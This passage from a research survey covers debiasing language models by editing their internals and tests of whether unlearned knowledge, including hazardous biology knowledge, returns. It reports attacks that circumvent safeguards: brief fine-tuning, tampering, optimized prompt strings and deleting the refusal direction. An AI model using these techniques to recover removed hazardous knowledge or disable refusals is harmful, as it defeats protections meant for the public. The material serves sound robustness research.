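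Orgad and colleagues then measured how well compression accounted for each kind of bias, using R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit to another explains. For profession prediction, the R² between compression and the sufficiency gap was 0.202 before retraining and 0.567 afterward. For the summed TPR gaps it rose from 0.049 to 0.449, and for the TPR-gap correlation from 0.046 to 0.304. When they replaced compression with CEAT, a version of WEAT that collects each word's activations from many Reddit sentences, R² never exceeded 0.08 for profession prediction, before or after retraining.

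These increases are evidence that an internal measurement can predict the return of a removed bias. Compression was a poor indicator of the models' bias at the time, but it better predicted their bias after a later change. Someone who looked only at outputs would have ranked the subsampled model as the least biased and had no warning of the rebound.

In coreference resolution, compression was a good indicator of bias even before retraining. The most successful debiasing method was counterfactual augmentation, which adds a copy of each training example with the genders swapped. It lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and reduced the performance gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences from 6.6 to 2.3 points. After retraining, the gap rose only to 3.7 points. Compression then had an R² between 0.71 and 0.78 with seven of the ten bias measures, while the R² for CEAT was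 at most 0.013.

The result has several limits. One measure, the summed gaps in false positive rates, went the other way. Its R² fell from 0.353 to 0.046, and subsampled models had the smallest gaps before retraining and the largest afterward. With DeBERTa, another language model, no R² for compression exceeded 0.25 after retraining. The data points also come from only four training strategies, repeated with different random seeds. The probe and the new classification layer are both linear functions of the same activations, so it is less surprising that the probe predicted what the new layer could use.

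All the models also retained some gender information. After scrubbing, a probe could still identify gender with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% on the original data, because the biographies of women and men differ in many words besides those removed. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models with less extractable gender information had less bias to regain, but it doesn't show what happens when a probe can't extract any.

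The choice of data for the probe matters just as much. A follow-up paper, *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022), measured compression for the same profession models on WinoBias, a set of sentences written to test coreference resolution. The R² between compression and the sufficiency gap after retraining dropped from 0.567 to 0.025. None of the other bias measures for the task correlated with compression on WinoBias either. A probe run on one dataset did not predict bias on another, even though the concept, the models and the type of probe were the same. This is a serious restriction for anyone who wants to reuse a debiased model, because the probe has to run on data from a task that the original developer may not know about.

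### Editing race and gender directions in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared debiasing a model through its prompt with debiasing it by editing its internals, and tested both methods outside the conditions in which they were known to work. They gave language models real resumes, varied the names and pronouns to suggest Black or white and male or female applicants, and asked whether to interview each one. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With a simple prompt, these instructions kept race gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points in all four open models tested.

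The researchers then added details that a real employer might supply. Some prompts named the company and its locations and included text about company culture from its careers page. Others told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even though the prompts still included the instructions against discrimination. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from about 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Having the models reason before answering removed these gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. Wherever bias emerged, it favored Black over white applicants and female over male applicants, and the models' stated reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

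For the open models, Karvonen and Marks also edited the activations, using affine concept editing, a method they take from Marshall and colleagues. They derived the race and gender directions from a synthetic set of short decision scenarios and tested them on the real resumes. The method works as follows:

1. At each layer, average the activations over all token positions, separately for texts about each of the two groups. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
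2. Subtract *r*₂ from *r*₁, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length one. This gives the direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, *b* = ½(*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*).
4. While the model processes a resume, subtract (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u* from every activation *v*, at every layer and token. Do this for both race and gender.

This edit sets the component along *u* to *b*, whereas direction ablation would set it to zero. If one group averages 7 along the direction and the other 5, *b* is 6, an ordinary value that favors neither group. Zero would be far from anything the model normally produces. In preliminary tests, setting the component to zero worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

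With the edit, gaps in interview rates were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the resume had no name and suggested race only through membership in an alumni network, either of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or of Georgetown or Emory. So a direction learned from explicit mentions of race, names and pronouns also reduced bias from a different kind of cue.

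The edit lowered general ability more in some models than in others. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points with the simple prompts. With the realistic ones, Gemma-3 12B accepted 67% of applicants after the edit, up from 53.5%. The edit probably made this model more lenient overall, because correcting bias can't explain the whole rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to it. Raising a disfavored group to the level of a favored group of the same size lifts the average by half the gap, so closing a race gap of 12 points accounts for 6 of the 13.5 points, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

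The experiment needs some care to interpret as evidence about prediction. Measuring along *u* after the edit would reveal nothing, as with direction ablation. The experiment is informative because a direction found in one dataset controlled decisions in another. The researchers also kept the edit running on every input, and their tests changed the prompts and resumes but not the weights. The model therefore had no chance to learn a way around the edit, as the retrained classifiers in the previous experiment did.

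Another edit transferred less well. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan (2025) erased a subspace related to race from two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, after finding it with distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of a representation that causally affects the output. Bias fell by only about half, and the edit generalized poorly across prompt templates. The cause of the different results is unclear because the two studies differ in model size, in how they found the directions and in what they replaced them with. Karvonen and Marks's edit may have transferred better because their synthetic data came from more than 100 scenario templates, and averaging over many templates tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one of them.

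Linear erasure also gives mixed results in classifiers. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, applied two linear methods, iterative nullspace projection and RLACE, to BERT models for two tasks. Both methods significantly reduced differences between writers of African American English and of mainstream US English when the models judged the sentiment of tweets, but neither significantly reduced gender bias when the models predicted professions. Earlier studies had reported larger improvements, but on test sets in which the professions had unequal numbers of women and men. He and colleagues found that an attribute can stay detectable within groups after erasure on pooled data. This may explain the failure on professions, since the true positive rate (TPR) gap compares women and men within the same profession.

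In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks also tried to predict bias from a model's activations before it appeared in the model's answers. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the choice between yes and no in the simple setting, where the models seemed fair. Models with more race and gender features among the most influential ones tended to show more bias in the realistic setting. Developers would want this kind of forecast, but the sample contained few models, and the researchers warn that the analysis gave them many opportunities to pick favorable patterns. Their attempts to predict which anti-discrimination instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

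### Debiasing without attribute labels

All of these erasure methods require labels for each person's gender or race, at least in the data used to find the direction to erase. Developers often lack these labels for privacy or legal reasons. Missing labels also limit what developers can check, because a probe for gender can't reveal bias about an unlabeled attribute.

BLIND, the method named in the 2022 paper's title, uses no such labels. During training, a second small classifier uses the main model's activations to predict whether the main model will answer correctly. If it can predict this without being given the task, the example probably contains a simple shortcut, such as a stereotype. Training then multiplies that example's weight by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability that the second classifier assigned to the actual outcome. At γ = 2, an example with *p* = 0.9 counts for a hundredth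 of its normal weight.

As Orgad and Belinkov increased γ, race and gender became harder to extract from BERT's activations, although the method did not use labels for either, and some output measures improved too. In profession prediction, the TPR-gap correlation, which measures how closely the gaps in true positive rate between women and men follow the stereotype in the data, fell from 0.81 to 0.69, while accuracy fell by about 4 points. However, the typical size of those gaps did not change.

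In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replace the labels with text people write about themselves. They train classifiers to predict whether readers of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would find an answer helpful. The country, gender or reputation of the answer's author might bias these predictions. Their method, H-SAL, computes how the embedding of each question and answer covaries with the embedding of the answer author's profile. It then deletes the 50 directions that covary most strongly with the profiles, and a new classifier is trained to predict helpfulness from what is left.

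On Stack Overflow, this reduced the gap in true positive rate between countries from 11.5 to 2.0 percentage points, averaged over three language models. The same kind of erasure using actual country labels reduced it to 3.4 points, and deleting 50 random directions left it at 10.8. The researchers suggest that profiles contain place names, employers and stylistic habits that a single label leaves out. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 3.9 points, depending on the attribute and site.

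The method was less successful elsewhere. On the site about the English language, neither method changed the country gap much. The gap there between more and less active users fell from 9.6 to 6.5, compared with 3.6 for erasure with labels. For gender on Stack Overflow, H-SAL increased the gap from 0.3 points to 1.5. No author appeared in both the training and the test data, so the reductions carried over to new people. But the task was always the same, and Shao and colleagues caution that the results may not transfer to other tasks or platforms, where people may reveal different things about themselves.

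## How often does unlearned knowledge come back?

Researchers can test for unlearned facts with questions that have right answers, whereas bias is a matter of degree. They can score a model before unlearning, after it, and again after an attack. Most of the questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Many come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark on hazardous knowledge in biology (WMDP-Bio), chemistry and cybersecurity.

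### What unlearning methods change

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a text more probable. Gradient ascent does the opposite for texts in the forget set. Nothing limits this process, so it can ruin the model's fluency along with the knowledge. A variant called Gradient Difference therefore also trains on the retain set in the usual way. It minimizes

loss = −*L*(forget) + α *L*(retain)

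where *L* is the ordinary training loss and α sets how much the retained material counts.

Preference-style losses come from the training that teaches chatbots to favor some replies over others. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as replies to avoid. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its loss for a text *x* as

−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)))

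where π(*x*) is the probability the current model gives the text, π₀(*x*) is the original model's probability, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. At the start, this loss pushes the probability down as strongly as gradient ascent does. The push fades once the text has become much less probable than it was originally.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets activations instead of output probabilities. At a chosen layer, it trains the model to move the activation *h* of each forget-set token toward *c*·*u*, a random direction *u* scaled by a factor *c*, by minimizing ‖*h* − *c*·*u*‖². A second term keeps retain-set activations close to their original values. LUNAR, the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), instead moves forget-set activations toward states in which the model already tends to reply that it cannot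 answer.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) sorts twelve recent methods into three families: those that change output probabilities, those that disturb representations, and those that train the model to reject questions about the topic. A model can satisfy any of these objectives and still have the knowledge in its weights.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

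If a tester retrains a model on forgotten facts and the model then knows them, the retraining may have taught them anew. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test that avoids this problem.

They count a fact as removed only if the weights no longer depend on it. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead, its weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights *U*(θ) and the answer *Y* should be zero. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it as follows:

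1. They collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them into five parts of 157 facts each.
2. They unlearn all five parts.
3. They fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the parts.
4. They test it on the fifth.

Learning when one event happened doesn't help a model date another, so if accuracy on the fifth part rises sharply, the retraining has probably undone whatever was hiding those facts.

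Deeb and Roger used Gradient Difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to make Llama 3 8B unlearn three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining. In every case, retraining on four parts of a set brought accuracy on the fifth to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing inflates this ratio somewhat. For example, if the original model scores 60%, 88% of that is 53%, which is about four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the event years when they strengthened RMU until the model was at the level of guessing even on knowledge it was supposed to keep.

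They also note that probes on RMU models fail to reach high accuracy, although jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. Low probe accuracy therefore gives false assurance that the knowledge is gone, probably because RMU scrambles the activations the probes are trained on while the weights still hold the facts.

To check that their test detects hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly had some. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the others was 82%. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering some facts would then not recover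 the rest. It also requires independent facts, so it can't measure whether a skill such as coding has been removed.

The results were different for facts that the researchers had added themselves. They fine-tuned a model on invented people with random birth years, then used unlearning methods to remove those years. After Gradient Difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. A control model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods came close to removing them completely. Recovery after RMU was still high.

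Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts in a superficial change that is easy to reverse, consistent with the thin wrappers Jain and colleagues described. They warn that unlearning looks more robust on such facts than on knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers usually want to remove. The warning is based on one dataset, but it matters for much of the field because models also learn about TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning.

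### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints from each training run. Adding one publicly released model gave them 65 in total. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. Five were prompt attacks, and six were tampering attacks that perturbed the model's activations or input embeddings, pruned its weights, or fine-tuned it on harmless or biological text.

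For each method, the table gives the WMDP-Bio accuracy of the checkpoint that best combined forgetting with general ability. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of longer answers.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
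| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

Most of these methods worked against prompt attacks, none of which raised any of the selected models above 39%. But tampering raised seven of the eight to at least 57%, including one that returned to the original model's level. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step added more than 25 points for six of the methods. Only TAR resisted tampering, but its model was of little use because it struggled with basic fluency.

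These results directly concern developers who release their weights. For a developer who keeps the weights private, tampering tests are useful if they help predict how well a new prompt attack will work. Che and colleagues therefore treated the prompt attacks as stand-ins for ones that haven't been invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute contributed its own attack, which the researchers outside the institute couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

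Fine-tuning thus gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can bring out, but one that is often far too high. For representation rerouting, prompts reached 28% and tampering 66%. Milder tampering was useful for comparing models, because those that recovered more after pruning or after fine-tuning on harmless text also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks, including the institute's, although that correlation was weaker.

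The researchers also fitted linear regressions to predict each model's worst result under prompt attacks. With four other prompt attacks as predictors, predicted and actual results correlated at *r* = 0.77 (*r*² = 59%). When the researchers could also choose tampering attacks as predictors, the correlation rose to 0.83 (*r*² = 69%).

All the models descend from one 8-billion-parameter model, and checkpoints from the same training run resemble one another, so 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than 64 independent successes. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine models that had been through different refusal training. Fine-tuning again tended to outperform prompts, but nine were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

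### Does retraining teach the knowledge anew?

Recovered knowledge is evidence of failed unlearning only if the attack didn't supply it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many attacks may supply it. They turned TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed. Fine-tuning it on questions about some of the authors significantly improved its answers about the others. Phi-1.5 had no knowledge of these authors to recover, so it must have learned patterns common to them, and an unlearned model would improve for the same reason.

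Even a prompt can carry information. Feng and colleagues examined an earlier attack that put an optimized string of 100 tokens before each question and scored almost 55% on WMDP-Bio. Such a string can encode about 1,500 bits, and specifying that many correct options takes about 1,430. The string therefore has room for the answers, but it is hard to see how it could contain them, because the earlier researchers optimized it on fewer than ten questions and the test has more than a thousand others. However, Feng and colleagues also produced a string with the help of a model that had memorized the test, and this string raised an ordinary small Llama model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

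Measured recovery also depends on the answer format. Under one prompt attack, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 53.9% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when the model had to write out its answer. Fine-tuning attacks produced a similar gap, especially on NPO models. Some of the apparently recovered knowledge may therefore be a recovered ability to choose letters. Deeb and Roger, and Che and colleagues, measured recovery with multiple-choice questions, so their figures may include this effect. But Pal found that multiple-choice tests often overstate how well unlearning has worked, because they ignore what the model writes freely.

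To test whether retraining recovers knowledge or teaches it anew, researchers can give the same retraining to a control model that never had the knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays. Another small experiment did this with models that had unlearned 20 writers from TOFU. Retraining on two of them raised the average probability of the right answers about the other 18 from 0.21 to 0.46 in a model unlearned with NPO, and from 0.001 to 0.26 in one unlearned with RMU. In a control model that had never seen any of the 20, the same retraining lowered it from 0.12 to 0.09. The shared patterns that Feng and colleagues found therefore can't explain the recovery in this experiment. The experiment also shows that facts learned in fine-tuning can survive unlearning.

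Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, answer the objection more directly. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and an "oracle" of the same size on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they gave both models the same training on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Because the two started with nearly the same behavior and saw the same new data, the difference must come from something left in the weights. An experiment with multiplication and division had the same result.

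A third model started from random weights and learned to reproduce the same oracle outputs. It picked up Korean about as slowly as the oracle. Lee and colleagues turned this into a method, in which they first unlearn a capability and then train a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. For three different unlearning methods, the copy relearned the capability more slowly than the model it imitated, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A cheaper version only partly randomizes the old weights before the imitation step:

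θ(new) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise, β scales it, and α sets how much of the old network to overwrite. At its strongest setting, this matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80% of the computation.

Some cases of relearning involve too little data to teach much. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on WMDP-Bio. After fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, while the original model scored 64.4%. Five examples can't have contained the biology for hundreds of questions, though they could have restored the model's ability to answer this kind of question.

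The form of the new examples may matter more than their topic, which the *BLUR* benchmark had identified as the main factor. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* tested the two separately and found that questions about other people, phrased like the forgotten ones, brought back the forgotten answers, while material about the same people in a different format did not. This fits that paper's earlier finding that unlearning mostly disables the stock wording of an answer. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when their format matched the data used for unlearning. A test in one format can therefore miss knowledge that a test in another would recover.

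An unlearned model can also relearn less than a control. *UNO* (2025) tested relearning in image generators by training them for 50 steps on 20 examples of the forgotten class. Unlearned generators of handwritten digits then produced the class less often than a generator retrained without it, while unlearned generators of celebrity faces produced it more often. Each test was run only once, but the models' behavior right after unlearning did not indicate which result would follow.

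### Recovery tests on newer methods

A small comparison from August 2026 applied several recovery tests to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One test deleted a direction from the activations, based on the average difference between the original and the unlearned model on forget-set prompts. Another fine-tuned the models on grade-school math problems, which contain no biology. The original model scored 73% on WMDP-Bio. In the table, ILU is a penalty meant to keep the forgetting stable under later fine-tuning, and IDK-AP trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. The last column shows how the math training changed the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

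| Unlearning method | Before | After deleting a direction | After math training | Change in MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28% | 54% | 70% | −3 |
| RMU with ILU | 34% | 58% | 58% | −6 |
| NPO | 27% | 56% | 49% | −2 |
| NPO with ILU | 27% | no confirmed recovery | 44% | +2 |
| Gradient Difference | 26% | no confirmed recovery | 54% | +30 |
| IDK-AP | 35% | 42% | 40% | −6 |

The evidence of hidden knowledge is clearest for the two RMU models, which recovered under both tests without gaining general knowledge. The higher scores of the Gradient Difference model and both NPO models are hard to interpret, because the Gradient Difference model had been so badly damaged that math training repaired its general abilities too, and the NPO models wrote incoherent text. IDK-AP recovered little.

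The RMU models' written answers after the direction deletion support Feng and colleagues' doubts about multiple choice. Among the sampled questions that these models newly got right, the written reasoning supported only 40 to 47% of the answers. The share was 60 to 63% for questions they had answered correctly all along, so some of the bad reasoning came from damage from unlearning. The comparison also included deleting the refusal direction, the part of the activations that controls whether a model declines a request. Only the RMU model with ILU had a clean refusal direction. Deleting it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but brought back no biology knowledge, so unlearning in that model, at least, wasn't merely a form of refusal.

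The unlearning method LUNAR changes a single weight matrix and keeps the model fluent, and it had appeared to resist several attacks on the model's internals. In a 2026 test, it was used to unlearn facts from invented legal contracts in Llama-2-7B. The model still gave the unlearned answer on about 5% of single tries, and for about 30% of questions it did so at least once in sixteen tries. If every question had the same 5% chance on each try, that share would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, so the leaks must have been concentrated in a minority of the questions.

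Repeated tries also help a model that is only guessing. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on TOFU by scoring the most revealing of *k* sampled answers. A model retrained without data on the forgotten authors scored 0.17 with one sample and 0.45 with sixteen. The scores were 0.21 and 0.56 for NPO, and 0.29 and 0.72 for the original model. Much of NPO's increase would therefore occur even in a model without the knowledge. The LUNAR test had no such control, so its rise from 5% to 30% doesn't by itself show that the facts were still there.

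Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the LUNAR model's first-try accuracy to 60%, but the reward indicates which guesses are right, so the model may have learned some of the answers during this training. Shifting the activations to reverse LUNAR's redirection restored 45% without using the original weights or supplying any answers. With access to the original weights, reversing the edit restored 100%. These reversals are much better evidence that LUNAR had hidden the facts, because a model that had lost them could not have produced them after so simple a change.

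Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed RULE, a method that samples answers during unlearning and adds those that leak to the forget set. With Gradient Difference as its base, RULE scored 0.001 with one sample and 0.011 with sixteen. Both scores are far below the retrained model's, so RULE suppresses the answers much more than never having learned them would. The researchers also evaluated RULE with the same kind of test it trains against.

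Xiao and colleagues report more robust removal of pretraining knowledge, using Deeb and Roger's test. They found that unlearning mostly moves activations along dominant components, the few directions in which they vary most, and that retraining easily reverses these changes. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that *T* steps of retraining undo along a direction with variance σ² is approximately

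1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*)

where *c* is a constant. If *cT* is 0.05, retraining undoes 99% of a change along a direction with variance 100, but only 5% along one with variance 1. Their method removes the dominant components from the unlearning loss, so that training works on the minor ones.

On WMDP-Bio, where the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 64%, retraining raised an RMU model's score from 27% to 50%. The best combination, which included a related technique for filtering the weight updates, rose only from 23% to 26%, and its MMLU score stayed within a point of the original's. The same combination rose from 26% to 32% on cybersecurity and from 26% to 31% on the years of historical events. So knowledge from pretraining doesn't always return under a test that the methods of 2024 failed. However, Xiao and colleagues did not test the models against jailbreaks or quantization, and Pal found that vulnerability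 to relearning can differ substantially from vulnerability to unrelated fine-tuning.

A model can also pass a relearning test because it has become bad at learning anything. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to how defenses preserve useful abilities. A defense can simulate a relearning attack during training and penalize any other difference between the attacked model and its earlier version, which also penalizes ordinary learning. Li and colleagues instead apply the same simulated update to an undefended copy and compare the two updated models, so that they penalize only changes caused by the defense.

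On TOFU and a second benchmark, this defense reduced relearning from harmful fine-tuning by about 30 points on average and from harmless fine-tuning by about 10, while accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points. When the researchers left the update out of the copy, relearning was similarly low, so the two defenses would have scored about equally on a relearning test. But without the update, the model learned new tasks less well than one with no defense.

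## Does locating the mechanism first make removal last?

Most unlearning methods use training to determine which weights change. Others first locate the components that produce the behavior and change only those, in the hope of leaving less of it to recover. In language models, researchers have mostly tried this with facts. Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which copy information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Earlier research found that MLPs store facts, so most of these experiments edit MLP weights.

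### Where a fact is carried and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In their example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The tester then restores the original activations at a few neighboring layers. The tracing effect of those layers is the fraction of the lost probability that returns, which is about one half if the probability rises to 0.46.

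The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. Their main editing method, ROME, changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place for a ROME edit, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

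The paper also tested edits that only lowered the probability of the true answer, because overwriting a fact is different from removing it. Across five versions of the editing problem and four editing methods, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers can store a fact and only some happen to do so. Information accumulates from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. An override may also leave the original storage intact, in which case the fact would be suppressed, not erased. The experiments measured whether edits worked immediately, including on paraphrases, but not whether they survived further training.

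### Looking a fact up and extracting it

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether removal lasts in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and argue that the kind of localization matters. They use the term "output tracing" for causal tracing and similar methods, which rate a component only by its effect on the final answer. Their alternative divides recall into two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in early layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the activations. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

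The stage at which a model is edited could matter because several later components may use the same early output. Suppose an early layer writes a number *s* that stands for the athlete's sport. One later component computes 2*s* to complete a sentence, and another computes 3*s* to pick an option in a multiple-choice question. Changing the 2 to 0 removes the answer only from sentence completions, while stopping the early layer from writing *s* removes it from both tasks.

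To find the lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, the researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer. Accuracy rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 7 in Gemma-7B and from layer 2 to layer 8 in the other two, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. Such probes need a few fixed categories, which general facts don't have, so for general facts the researchers first identified the components that directly affect the output, and then the MLPs that act through those components.

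They then fine-tuned the models, changing only the chosen components. The table shows the results of making a model unlearn every basketball player's sport. Output tracing here uses attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 25%.

| Weights that training could change | Still answers "basketball" in the original prompt | Still chooses basketball in multiple choice |
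|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11% |
| Components found by attribution patching | 0% | 77% |
| Components found by causal tracing | 20% | 85% |
| Random components | 95% | 82% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 28% |
| Whole model | 0% | 20% |

Attribution patching gives the clearest example of a misleading location. Editing the components it picked worked perfectly on the training prompt, but the model still gave the correct sport when the question had another format. The lookup edit and an edit to the whole model both carried over to the new format, where they left accuracy below chance. In this test, removal carried over much less well when the edit targeted the wrong components than when it covered the whole model.

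The lookup edit had a larger advantage when the task was to make the models assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 individual athletes. It was the only method that made the models reliably choose that sport in multiple-choice questions, and it beat the other methods by more than 40%.

Guo and colleagues also used Deeb and Roger's relearning test. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits placed by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. However, edits to the whole model, to all MLPs and to random components were competitive with the lookup edits on this test too. The test was uninformative for the more general facts, because no model regained more than 7%.

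After output-tracing edits, probes trained on the unedited athletes could still predict the edited athletes' true sport from early layers, with peak accuracy of almost 100%. Their accuracy was lowest after lookup edits. This agrees with the relearning result but is weaker evidence, because the researchers had also used probes to choose the lookup layers.

Another experiment suggests why ordinary training often misses the lookup stage. The researchers trained a mask that switched off about 6 million weights to change a set of facts. When the mask could switch off weights anywhere in the model, it switched off 1.3% of those in the extraction heads but only 0.10% of those in the lookup MLPs. Extraction components have a strong, direct effect on the answer, so training can quickly make the answer less likely by changing them.

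### Forming an answer and reading it out

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, make a similar distinction between forming an answer and reading it out, but for each token separately. They used TOFU's fictitious authors and two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a full model trained on all the authors and a retain model that had never seen 5% of them. On answers about the missing authors, the retain model predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, since much of an answer is ordinary wording. Replacing one of its activations, at the last token position, with the full model's activation from the same layer raised accuracy to 100%.

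A replacement at the last layer has to work, because only the output layer comes after it, so it is more informative to see how early the replacement starts to work. Kim and colleagues define the boundary between formation and readout as the earliest layer at which the replacement works and keeps working at every later layer. This boundary varied widely between tokens. From that layer on, a model that never learned the fact can turn the activation into the right answer, so the remaining layers don't need to store anything specific to the fact.

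A developer normally has no retain model, so the unlearning method, TULIP, estimates the boundary with the logit lens:

1. For each token of an answer in the forget set, find the earliest layer from which the logit lens ranks that token first at every later layer.
2. Train the model to make the activation at that layer perpendicular to the output layer's vector for the token, by minimizing the square of the cosine between them.
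3. Meanwhile, keep the activations for the retain set close to their original values at every layer.

TULIP's forgetting loss changes only the layers up to the boundary. TOFU compares each unlearned model statistically with the retain model, and a low *p*-value means that the test detected a difference. TULIP's *p*-value averaged 0.89 over three runs, compared with 0.54 for LUNAR and 0.14 for RMU. It was 0.81 on paraphrased questions and 0.92 with the weights rounded to 8 bits.

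Rounding to 4 bits lowered TULIP's score to 0.30, below LUNAR's 0.45. Kim and colleagues suspect that a change along a single direction is too localized to survive coarse rounding. A precise edit may therefore be more fragile than a broad one under some shifts.

Hazardous knowledge from pretraining was harder to remove. TULIP reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65% to 37%, which was the best result in the comparison but still well above guessing. The model's MMLU score also fell by 6 points. The paraphrasing and rounding tests do not retrain the model, so they do not show whether TULIP's edits would survive relearning. Finding no trace of the knowledge with the logit lens after TULIP would add little evidence that it is gone, because TULIP trains the model directly against that measurement.

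Editing only the readout can produce the opposite of what TULIP aims for. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* shows that changing only a classifier's final layer can bring accuracy on the forgotten data close to zero and preserve accuracy on the remaining data, while leaving the hidden features unchanged.

### Traces of a concept in the weights

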